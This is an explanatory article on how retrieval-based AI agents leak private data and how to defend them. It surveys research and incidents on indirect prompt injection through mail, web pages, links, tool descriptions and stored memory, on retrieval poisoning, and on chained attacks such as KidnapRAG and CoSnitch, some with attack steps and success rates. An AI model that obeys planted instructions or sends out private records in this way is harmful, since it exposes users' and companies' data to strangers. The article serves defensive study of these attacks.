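# How AI agents built on retrieval systems leak private data, and how to prevent it

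## What a RAG agent is and what counts as exfiltration

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer. Researchers coined the term in 2020. Companies adopted the design because it lets a model answer from documents outside its training data, such as an internal handbook or last week's contract, without retraining. A RAG agent is a language model that decides over several steps what to retrieve and which tools to use. Besides answering questions, it may be able to send an email, fetch a web page or save a file.

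Those abilities create a privacy problem because the same program reads a company's private records, reads text written by strangers, and can send messages out. Someone who gets a few sentences in front of the model may be able to make it collect the records and pass them on. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit with an email, showed that such an attack was practical against a commercial product. Data can also leak without anyone outside the company doing anything.

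### Plain RAG, step by step

A plain RAG system searches once, answers the person who asked and can do nothing else. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into chunks, often about a paragraph each. A small chunk isolates a fact but may lose the sentence that explains it, while a large one brings in irrelevant material and takes up more of the model's input. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The system stores these vectors in an index, next to the text they came from.

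When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*. The retriever looks for the chunks whose vectors *c* lie nearest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

sim(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The score approaches 1 as the vectors' directions align. The retriever takes the few highest-scoring chunks, and the system pastes their text into the prompt alongside the developer's instructions and the user's question. The model uses the whole prompt to write its answer.

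The score measures only closeness of meaning. A paragraph from a payroll file, or one written by an outsider, ranks as high as any other that fits the question equally well. The system checks who may read a chunk, or who wrote it, only if developers add those checks.

### What an agent adds

Plain RAG retrieves once and then generates, so it can't search again if the first results are bad. *SoK*, a survey of RAG agents (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes this control flow as strictly static. An agent runs in a loop instead. The model takes in everything gathered so far and picks an action: search, reason, use another tool, or stop and answer. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a request to a program with arguments that the model composes, such as search terms or the recipient, subject and body of an email. Ordinary code runs the call and adds the result to the model's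 input, and the model then picks its next action.

Mishra and colleagues put this in mathematical form. Slightly simplified, it comes to two lines:

*a*ₜ ∼ π( · | *M*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {*o*ₜ}

*M*ₜ is the agent's working memory at step *t*, which begins with the user's question. The policy π is the model's tendency to pick one action over another given that memory, *a*ₜ is the action it picks, and *o*ₜ is the result, such as a retrieved passage or a tool's output. Under their definition, a RAG agent must run such a loop, base its search queries on what it has already found, call the retriever as a tool, and keep its memory between steps.

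The second line is the more worrying one, because a passage that the agent reads at step two is still in memory at step six unless the system has trimmed or summarised it away. As the first line shows, that passage can influence every choice in between, including which private source to search next and what address to put in the recipient field. A hostile passage can therefore redirect the rest of an agent's task, whereas in plain RAG it can spoil one answer.

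### An example: the company assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built as a RAG agent. The assistant can read four private sources, or stores of non-public data: the employee's mailbox, an index of company documents, the history of earlier chats, and the customer database. It also has five outgoing channels, or routes for information to leave.

| Outgoing channel | How information leaves through it |
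|---|---|
| Answer to the user | The employee reads it, and may paste or forward it |
| Links and images in the answer | The web address can contain data, which reaches the site when someone follows the link or the screen loads the image |
| Web requests | Fetching a page sends its address to the server, along with anything the model wrote into that address |
| Saved files | Anyone with access to the folder can open the file |
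| Outgoing mail | Every recipient gets the text and the attachments |

An employee asks the assistant to prepare for a customer call by finding the contract's renewal date, checking for open complaints, and emailing a summary to the account manager. The assistant searches the document index, queries the customer database, reads the customer's recent messages in the mailbox, then writes and sends the summary. This routine task combines three private sources, an outgoing channel, and several messages from people outside the company in one agent loop.

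### Why retrieved text can act as an instruction

The agent should use the customer's messages as information for the summary, without following any instructions in them. In most software a developer can enforce this, because commands and data travel separately. A language model receives both in one stream of text, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, likewise say that language models lack an explicit separation of the two, a safety feature found in other areas of computer science.

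NIST compares the weakness to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The comparison is partly helpful, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it misleads people about the remedy. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the data separately, so that the database can never run the data. A language model has no equivalent place for the data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far.

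Labels in a model's input mark which text came from the system's developer, the user or a tool, and the model is trained to rank these sources in that order. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how strongly these labels affect the model's internal activity. The researchers recorded that activity while the model processed identical passages under different labels, then trained simple classifiers to recover the label from it. Because only the label varied, the classifiers could learn nothing else. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the user's words as tool output, the label an instruction hidden in a web page would carry. In all four models tested, the way the text sounded outweighed its new label. The classifiers gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, and never more than a 20% probability of being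 tool output.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% when it registered most. These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a commercial product, because the researchers chose the surrounding text to produce a wide spread and ran their classifiers only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. But the gap is still strong evidence that the confusion helps attacks succeed.

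There is some disagreement about whether this can be fixed. Ye and colleagues treat a reliable boundary inside the model as an open research goal. David C thinks a complete fix may never come, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. Under either view, someone securing the company assistant now has to assume that some retrieved text will steer the model.

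### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means giving a model text that overrides the instructions it should follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content the model reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. The candidate does this without accessing the recruiter's system or needing the recruiter to do anything unusual.

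Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave an early description of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves text, an attacker can plant instructions wherever the application is likely to look. To test this, they built a mock assistant much like the one above, which could search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes between sessions. An instruction in an incoming email could make the assistant forward that email to the user's contacts, where other assistants might read it. Another instruction made the assistant save a copy of it in the notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, and then it followed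 the planted instruction again.

These demonstrations all used prepared content and no real accounts, and the paper gives no success rates. But the researchers also tested Bing Chat, then a live Microsoft product running on GPT-4. Invisible text on a web page steered the chatbot, and prompts that the chat window would have blocked were not blocked when they came from a page.

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker needs to control. A direct attacker needs access to the system as a user, while an indirect attacker needs to be able to alter something the system will read, and the user is often the victim. A login page therefore does a good deal against direct injection by outsiders but very little against indirect injection, since a stranger needs only an employee's email address to send a message to the mailbox the company assistant reads.

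### Leakage, exfiltration and three cases

Leakage is private information reaching someone not entitled to it, whether or not anyone intended it. Exfiltration is leakage that an attacker causes on purpose. Other sources use these terms differently. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) repeats a NIST definition, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", which doesn't mention intent. IBM's *What is data exfiltration?* includes intent and equates exfiltration with data theft. Many security teams use leakage only for accidents, and NIST's *data loss* entry lists theft and leakage as two separate ways of exposing data. The broader sense of leakage is more useful for agents because the first sign of trouble is usually a record in the wrong place, found before anyone knows how it got there.

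MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes the typical form of exfiltration through an agent in *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. A tool call carries sensitive data in its arguments to an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls, as part of an action that seems legitimate. The definition covers tools that write, such as those that send mail or edit documents. This is a little too narrow, since Greshake and colleagues had already noted that operations meant for reading, such as a search or a page fetch, can also carry information out.

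The company assistant can leak in three different ways, and they call for different defences.

A stranger sends an employee an email with instructions hidden in it. Days later, the employee asks the AI assistant to summarize the week's mail. The assistant reads the email and, following the hidden instructions, looks up customer records and sends them to the stranger's server in the address of a web request. This is exfiltration by indirect prompt injection. It is also a zero-click attack, because the victim only has to use the system normally.

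**A user extracts data by asking.** An employee with no right to see salaries asks the assistant about them, and the assistant's own account can open the personnel folder. The data leaves in the answer, and the attacker has a valid login. NIST notes that a user can sometimes get the full text of database rows or a PDF simply by requesting it, even when developers want the model only to summarise them in general terms. The attack is worthwhile because, according to MITRE's *Data from AI Services*, companies may configure agents to reach tools and data that their users cannot reach directly.

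**Data can leak without an attack.** Suppose an employee asks the assistant to draft a reply to a customer. The assistant includes the discount the company gave another customer, because both customers' contracts scored well in the search, and the employee skims the draft and sends it. This is leakage but not exfiltration. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would find none, and the employee was entitled to see both contracts, but the recipient was not.

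## Mapping what the agent can read and where it can send it

In all three cases, the company assistant could read a private record and had a way to pass it on. Anyone securing the assistant therefore needs to list what it can read and every route by which information can leave before choosing a defence.

### Why tools widen the leakage surface

In plain RAG, the answer returns to the person who asked. If that person may read every document in the index, the system can't show them anything they aren't entitled to see. An agent loses this protection because it can pass data to third parties and combine several private sources in one message. The customer discount leaked this way. Planted instructions can spoil an answer or steal data, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that they can also make a tool-using agent run code or take actions that can't be undone.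 However, an agent that writes its own search terms can make it harder for a user to extract documents by asking for them.

Checking an agent's final answer is not enough to protect private data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that developers could enforce privacy this way when a model only answered questions. An agent exposes data earlier, in the queries it writes, the rows it gets back, the arguments it gives to tools and the notes it saves. A note saved in one session can appear in a different user's session. *Silent Egress* (2026) recorded an agent's network traffic and showed that sensitive data left through tool calls, where a check on the visible text could not catch it.

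El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tried to measure how much an audit of final answers misses. They ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each scenario contained private fields and a list of the ones the task required, and disclosing any other private field counted as a leak. A single agent leaked in its final answer in 43.2% of runs. When a coordinating agent split the work among several others, the figure fell to 27.2%, but the agents sent each other unnecessary private fields in 68.8% of runs. In total, 68.9% of the multi-agent runs leaked through answers, messages or shared memory, so an audit of final answers alone would have missed leaks in 41.7% of all multi-agent runs.

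The drop in answer leakage is a fair comparison, but the 68.9% and 43.2% figures aren't comparable, because the first covers three channels and the second covers only one. A message between two of a company's own agents counts as leakage here only if someone without the right to see it can read it, for instance in a log. The large-scale results also leave out tool-call arguments, which are more likely than internal messages to reach an outsider.

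### From internal use to leakage

Reading a record and revealing it are separate events, and a useful map keeps them apart. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, do this with a model they call CIPL, short for Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage. Data passes through four stages:

*S* → selection → *z* → assembly → *x* → execution → *y* → observation → *o*

When the employee asks about salaries, the private source, *S*, is the personnel folder. Selection picks out some of its content, *z*, and assembly puts *z* into the model's input, *x*. Execution produces a result, *y*, which may include tool calls as well as text. The attacker sees only *o*, the part of *y* that the system makes observable, which might be the answer, the arguments of a tool call, or whatever a tool returned.

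To count leaks, Huang and colleagues divide private content into units, such as records or documents. For the attacker's *j*-th question, *U*ⱼ is the set of units the system selected and *V*ⱼ is the set the attacker can recover from what is visible. Over *n* questions, the totals are:

RN = |*U*₁ ∪ *U*₂ ∪ … ∪ *U*ₙ| (different units selected internally)

EN = |*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂ ∪ … ∪ *V*ₙ| (different units the attacker recovers)

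They also calculate the complete extraction rate, which is the share of questions for which the attacker recovers every selected unit (*U*ⱼ ⊆ *V*ⱼ), and the any-extracted rate, which is the share for which the attacker recovers at least one.

Suppose the employee asks three questions, and the assistant retrieves two salary records each time.

| Question | Records selected | Records recovered |
|---|---|---|
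| 1 | Ana, Ben | Ana |
| 2 | Ben, Chloe | Ben, Chloe |
| 3 | Chloe, Dev | None |

Four different records reached the model, so RN is 4. The employee recovered three of them, so EN is 3. Only the second of the three questions exposed every record selected for it, so the complete extraction rate is 1/3. Two of the questions exposed at least one record, so the any-extracted rate is 2/3. The employee didn't recover Dev's salary, but it was in the model's input, and a differently worded question might have exposed it. RN is the safer number for a defender to plan around, because EN depends on how skilled and persistent this particular attacker was.

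### What leaked from memory, retrieval and tools

Huang and colleagues applied the model to four small systems. Two were agents with a memory of earlier records, one working with health records and the other browsing the web. The third was a retrieval system, and the fourth was a tool workflow tested in two versions. The attacker could see the tool call's arguments in one version and the tool's output in the other. In each test, the attacker was a user with no inside access who asked 30 questions. They repeated each test five times on each of five language models: two from MiniMax, plus Qwen3.5-plus, DeepSeek and GPT-4o. The percentages below are the lowest and highest averages among the five models.

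| System | Items stored | Items retrieved per question | Everything selected came out | At least one item came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, health records | 200 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Memory, web agent | 200 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 5 | 2 | 0–21% | 80–98% |
| Tools, arguments visible | 5 | 2 | 26–100% | 27–100% |
| Tools, returned output visible | 5 | 2 | 36–100% | 37–100% |

Over the 30 questions, the health-records agent selected 55 different records from memory, and the attacker recovered all of them. The attacker also recovered all 57 records that the web agent selected. In a separate comparison of attack variants, however, the attacker recovered nothing from the health-records agent when it ran on Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the 100% recovery in the main results.

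The system often leaked private data, but usually only part of what it retrieved. With GPT-4o, all five documents reached the model at some point and the attacker recovered four. The partial results may owe a lot to how the researchers worded their requests. In the paper's sample questions, the attacker requests a single private sentence, but the system retrieved two items, so the leak would count as partial even if the model complied fully. A blunt request for everything raised the rate of complete extraction to between 92% and 100% on the three models tested.

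In the tool workflow, leakage depended on which intermediate output the attacker could see. GPT-4o leaked something in nearly every attempt in both versions, but it leaked the complete set in 49% of attempts through the arguments and 100% through the returned output. The MiniMax and Qwen models leaked about ten percentage points more often through returned output than through arguments, while DeepSeek leaked almost everything either way. These leaks came from the attack, since something leaked in at most 7% of attempts when the questions kept the task but dropped the request for private content.

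The counts also miss some leaks because they require an exact match. The researchers read 200 outputs by hand and found useful private information in 100, including 12 that the automatic check had marked as clean.

None of these percentages can be used as the leak rate of a deployed product. Huang and colleagues built the retrieval and tool systems as controlled tests and did not try to reproduce the complexity of a real deployment, where a product might check permissions before selection or hide its tool calls from users. The experiment also doesn't isolate memory as the cause of the higher rate, because the memory systems held 200 items, the others held five, and the questions differed. The attacker was the person typing, so the experiment didn't test instructions planted in an email. The results are still a good reason to test each visible output separately, since the same model and data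 leaked differently through different outputs.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known test for attacks by people who aren't users comes from the developer Simon Willison (2025). *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could control), and a way to communicate externally. The company assistant has all three once it can read incoming mail and fetch a web page.

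Reviewing tools one at a time can miss the danger, because tools that are harmless alone may leak data when combined. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe an attack in which one tool fetches a public post containing instructions, a second reads a private file and a third emails it. They assume that no attacker has compromised any of the tools. Of 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, they identified 1,062 that an attacker could use in such a chain. Sometimes a single integration is enough. Willison's example is GitHub's official tool server, which could read issues filed by strangers, read private code repositories, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

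### Is removing one element enough?

In principle, this kind of theft fails if planted instructions never reach the agent, if there is no private data to collect, or if nothing can get out to the attacker, however obedient the model is. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule: until models can reliably refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of three similar properties in a session unless a person supervises it. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing anything, such as deleting a file, as well as sending data out.

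Meta describes several options for an email agent, which also apply to the company assistant. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it would miss messages from new customers, and a trusted sender could still forward a hostile message. It could work without private data, but that would defeat its purpose. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Willison recommends restricting what the agent sends because this usually reduces its usefulness the least.

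It is hard to know that an element is really gone. In both of the following products, someone had reasonably believed that the outgoing channel was under control. Microsoft had restricted outgoing links and images in Copilot before EchoLeak, but Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025) reports that the filter missed an alternative way of writing them, and that an approved Microsoft domain could relay requests to other sites. Willison's running archive, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, includes a newer case. Anthropic let Claude's page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a site full of such links could get Claude to spell out a user's name, letter by letter, through the links it chose to follow. Anthropic has closed that gap.

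Removing untrusted content is no more certain to work. Meta's rule applies within a session, but the company assistant keeps its chat history between sessions. Greshake and colleagues showed that an instruction in an agent's saved notes can survive a reset, so a new session that loads old notes can't be assumed free of untrusted content. The model itself may also be the problem. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) showed that a model tampered with during training can send out session memory through ordinary tool calls.

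Even a perfect removal leaves other harms in place. The employee who asks for salaries needs no planted text or route outside the company, and the discount leaked without an attacker. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft, while a hijacked agent can do other damage with its tools. Likewise, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, available for ChatGPT since June 2026, limits outgoing network requests, but hostile text in a file can still distort the answer.

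Some recent evidence suggests that an agent might keep all three elements and still be safe. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent, Claude Code, with automatic screening of actions turned on. This is a strong result, but even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, and they weren't fully independent because they came from 72 scenarios. An attacker who can send thousands of emails may need only one to work. Willison wants more independent confirmation. The evaluation also tested a different product from the company assistant, so it would be unwise to rely on it as a reason to leave a route open there.

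### The map for the company assistant

The map is a grid with a row for each private source and a column for each outgoing channel. Each cell pairs a source with a channel through which its data could leave. In the grid below, "used" marks the pairs that the customer-call task needs, assuming the assistant also shows the employee its summary. "Open" marks the pairs that exist even though the task doesn't need them.

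| Private source | Answer | Links and images | Web requests | Saved files | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Used | Open | Open | Open | Used |
| Document index | Used | Open | Open | Open | Used |
| Chat history | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Customer database | Used | Open | Open | Open | Used |

Four sources and five channels give 20 source-channel pairs, and the task needs six. Plain RAG with one index has one pair, as long as the chat window shows the answer as plain text and loads no images. The 14 pairs the task doesn't need should be cut first. Removing web requests eliminates four pairs, one for each source, and leaves 16. Removing the customer database would eliminate five, but the task depends on it.

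New tools add pairs just as quickly. A translation service run by another company is a channel, even if it doesn't look like one, because the assistant has to send it text. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker can design a tool so that an agent picks it and passes it the agent's working context as an argument. Every third-party tool therefore needs its own column, and the translation service brings the total to 24 pairs. A ticketing system that the assistant can both read and write would add a row and a column to the original grid, for a total of 5 × 6 = 30.

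The map should also record who can write to each source. Strangers can send email to the mailbox, and the document index may hold contracts and attachments from outside. In a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agent, recorded in Willison's archive, the instructions entered the customer records through a web form. Chat history can contain text copied from any of these sources. All four of the assistant's private sources may therefore carry untrusted content, so tools rarely divide into "private" and "untrusted" as neatly as the trifecta suggests.

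### Why the number of pairs does not measure risk

Removing the answer channel would eliminate four pairs but make the assistant nearly useless. Removing web requests would also eliminate four, and it would close a route to any server on the internet. The pairs also differ in risk. Chat history shown in an answer may only remind an employee of an earlier question, whereas the customer database combined with web requests could expose thousands of records to a stranger.

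Security researchers have long used weights for this reason. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) builds on a common measure of a conventional program's attack surface, which divides the damage an attacker could do through each entry point by the effort needed to use it. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source personal assistant, multiplies several factors for each exposed interface, including how critical the affected resource is, how much extra privilege an attacker could gain and how long the weakness stays exploitable. Such weights are more informative than a count, but someone has to estimate them, so the total can look more precise than it is.

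A lower count can even accompany worse security. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which shrinks the attack surface. In the company assistant, dropping saved files would remove four pairs, but employees might then have it email them drafts instead. In May 2026, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak files even through emails to its own user, because opening them loaded images from outside servers.

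Pairing each source with each channel also misses leaks that combine sources. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tool-using agents, lists a form of exfiltration in which an agent combines harmless pieces of data into something sensitive. A meeting date from the mailbox, a company name from the database and a price from a draft document might together reveal a planned takeover. Four sources can combine in 15 ways, counting each source alone, so five channels give 75 routes instead of 20. Of the protections that Lahjouji and Colaco surveyed, only information-flow control covers both this kind of leak and inferences that build up over a session. It labels data and enforces in code where the data may go.

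Finally, what the agent sends through a channel can end up in a source it later reads. If the assistant saves a summary of an employee's mail to a shared folder and the document index covers that folder, the answer to a colleague's question can include the contents of the mailbox. On the grid, each step looks internal and harmless. An arrow from each such channel to the source it feeds shows these routes. In the company assistant, the arrows start at saved files and outgoing mail.

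## Finding the ways an attacker's instructions reach the agent

Outsiders can get text into all four of the company assistant's private sources. An attacker can also put a prompt in a link or in the description of an add-on tool, which goes straight into the model's input. Whoever trained the model may have trained it to steal data. The table lists seven entry points.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What the victim must do |
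|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Anyone who knows an employee's address | Ask a question that brings the message up |
| Web pages | The site's owner, people who post comments, anyone who breaks into the site | Ask for something that leads the agent to the page |
| Shared documents | Colleagues, suppliers, and customers whose tickets or reviews go into the index | Ask a question the document matches |
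| Link parameters | Anyone who can put a link in front of an employee | Click it while logged in |
| Tool descriptions and add-ons | The tool's developer, or whoever runs its server | Install the tool once |
| Stored memory | The agent itself, acting on text from another entry point | Start another conversation |
| The model | Anyone who trained, fine-tuned or repackaged it | Deploy it, then ask an ordinary question |

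### Mail, web pages and shared documents

An attacker can use email to target a specific company and even a specific employee. A shared document can reach more people. A support ticket or product review may enter the document index by a legitimate route. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that one planted document can then affect every user whose question retrieves it.

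Planted instructions are already on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) notes that site owners, contributors and adversaries can all add them to a page. Google looked for them in an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, April 2026). Google reported that many early hits were only articles about prompt injection. It mostly found site owners who seemed to be running experiments or pranks (quoted in Slashdot, *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*). A scan of public pages misses malicious emails, so this is weak evidence about the risk to a company that someone has chosen to target.

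### Getting past the search

A malicious email can affect the agent only if it is among the few chunks that the retriever passes on. Many earlier demonstrations skipped this retrieval step, for example by having the user ask about the "latest email" and making that email the malicious one.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted documents would be retrieved from 11 document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They took 100 questions from each collection, planted one document per question, and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Documents containing only a malicious instruction never did. When the researchers put a short string tuned to the embedding model before the instruction, the document appeared nearly every time on most collections and usually more than 80% of the time on the hardest ones. Tuning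 the string required only ordinary paid access to the embedding model and cost as little as $0.21 per question.

The zero for untuned text was measured with an instruction that had nothing to do with the questions. An attacker who can guess the topic does much better. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each of 162 long scientific questions. When the documents contained two random words from the question, at least one reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. This test was easier for the attacker than Chang's, because it used more planted documents, counted more results and searched a collection of only about 5,000 documents. Even so, a customer writing to the company assistant's mailbox could easily guess words that a question might contain,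 such as "contract" and "renewal".

An attack's chance of success depends on several features of the system. Chang and colleagues found that planted text worked least often where many genuine documents closely matched the question, so a question about an obscure supplier is probably more exposed than one about a major customer. Knowing the embedding model also helps the attacker, since a string tuned to one small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search, and adding a keyword search or a second ranking step might stop some attacks. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) identifies two more factors, both settings that developers often treat as routine. Returning more results leaves more room for planted text, and overlapping chunks can put the same passage in the index several times.

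For the attack to work, the system must retrieve the malicious text and the model must follow its instructions. Chang and colleagues tested both steps together by adding one malicious email to a real user's mail from the Enron archive, then asking ordinary questions about common subjects. In a system of several cooperating agents running GPT-4o, the email led to the theft of private login keys in up to 80% of trials. A single GPT-4o agent ran the malicious code in at most 4% of trials. The researchers suspect that the agent running the code relied on another agent and never received the email itself. But they also adapted the attack text for the multi-agent system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several agents.

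### Why repeated searching helps the attacker

Plain RAG gives planted text one chance per question. An agent may search a dozen times, and as Mishra and colleagues note, every search is another opportunity to meet injected content. If each search has probability *p* of returning the text, and the searches are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* searches returns it is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

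Take an illustrative *p* of 5%. One search gives 5%, and twelve give 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

The 46% figure is neither a forecast nor a worst case, because it assumes that searches are independent. In practice, an agent working on one task keeps asking about related things, and some systems even attach the user's original question to every search, as *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes. Text that misses the first search will then probably miss the next one too. If all twelve searches returned identical results, the chance of retrieving the planted text would stay at 5%. If the searches covered twelve separate topics and the planted text could match only one of them, the chances would add up to 60%.

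Agents also rewrite the user's question before searching, which can make planted text that copies the question less likely to be retrieved. In one of Chang and colleagues' email tasks with GPT-4o, text containing the copied question reached the top five results 56% of the time, while text containing a tuned string always did.

The formula is least useful after the first success, because one planted document can make the agent go looking for another.

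### KidnapRAG: steering the next search

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) presents an attack that uses this effect. The attacker can publish documents that the agent might find and can see any reasoning and search terms the product displays, but has no access to the model, its instructions or the retriever.

The documents have three roles. A "bait" document matches a search the agent is likely to make. It presents the original question as faulty and suggests a different search, on a subject the attacker made up. Since no genuine document mentions that subject, the attacker's next document has no competition in the search results. One or more "chain-link" documents then suggest further searches, which keep the agent from returning to the user's question. The final document supplies the answer the attacker wants.

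The researchers tried this on two agent frameworks, four models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, and three sets of questions that require combining several facts. Across the twelve combinations, the attacker's answer appeared in 23% to 78% of responses. Accuracy also fell, from 75% to 20% for a Llama model on one question set. The sequence of the material mattered more than its content. With QwQ-32B on the same questions, the chain succeeded 51% of the time, but 6% when the researchers merged all the material into a single document. Hiding the agent's reasoning and search terms from the attacker helped only partly. In the framework tested this way, the attack still succeeded in 23% to 38% of cases.

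These figures apply to an attacker who has largely solved the problem of getting planted documents retrieved. Choi and colleagues planted five documents for each search they had observed, copied the search terms into them, and assumed that the search system would index them. They measured only wrong and attacker-chosen answers, and their tests involved no private data. To steal data, an attacker would also have to steer the agent to a private source and then get the results out. KidnapRAG is good evidence that outsiders can control what an agent looks for next, but it doesn't show how often they could steal data.

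### Links that become prompts

Some assistants accept a prompt inside a web address, so a link can open the assistant with text already in the input box. In some products the user still has to press Enter, but in others the prompt has run immediately. In both cases the assistant receives the text as the user's own message, without a search, so a defence that treats only retrieved text as untrusted will miss it. SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, also began with one click on a link.

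Marketers already use this technique. Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The links were typically behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and the prompts asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were all real businesses, and none were stealing data. But there are free tools for making such links, so a thief would need little skill to copy the method.

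### Tool descriptions and add-ons

An agent chooses tools by reading descriptions that the tools' developers wrote. *MCP-38* describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a description to make the agent prefer a malicious tool or put extra data into its tool calls. The person approving the tool may never see these instructions, because the text on the approval screen can differ from what the model receives.

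*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) examines an attacker who runs one of the tool servers that the victim has connected. The attacker controls the descriptions of the tool and its parameters, as well as the results it returns, and the frameworks pass all of this to the model without validating it. Someone on the victim's side must first install the tool, but the attacker can then rewrite its description at any time, so the model may read text that the victim never approved.

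### Stored memory and CoSnitch

Memory turns a single exposure into a lasting one. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models this in two steps, given here with slightly different symbols:

*L*ₜ = *U*(*L*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*L*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

After each session, an agent with long-term memory chooses what to keep from everything that happened, including what its tools returned. If the agent read a hostile web page during the session, the page's instructions can be saved too, even though the attacker has no access to the memory store. When the user later makes a new request, the system retrieves the relevant memories and gives them to the model, and these can include the attacker's instructions.

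In August 2026, *CoSnitch* (2026), a report by the security firm Varonis, described three flaws in Microsoft Copilot Personal. A crafted link could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded. The prompt could make Copilot search the victim's connected mail, files and calendar, then send out the results in the address of a web page it fetched. Separately, if a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot save an instruction to its permanent memory while the user saw a normal summary.

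The saved instruction applied to every later conversation until the user found and deleted it in the memory settings. Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device did not remove it. In one example, the researchers used a saved memory to make Copilot treat a known software vulnerability as harmless. They demonstrated data theft only through the link, but Varonis argues that a saved instruction could also forward data. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a separate attack chain against Microsoft's Copilot products that combined hijacked memory with data theft.

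Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on August 18, 2026. Varonis saw no sign that criminals had used it. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft made the fix on its own servers and hasn't explained it. If the fix only blocks new entries in Copilot's saved memories, old ones would remain, so people who used Copilot before the patch should still check them.

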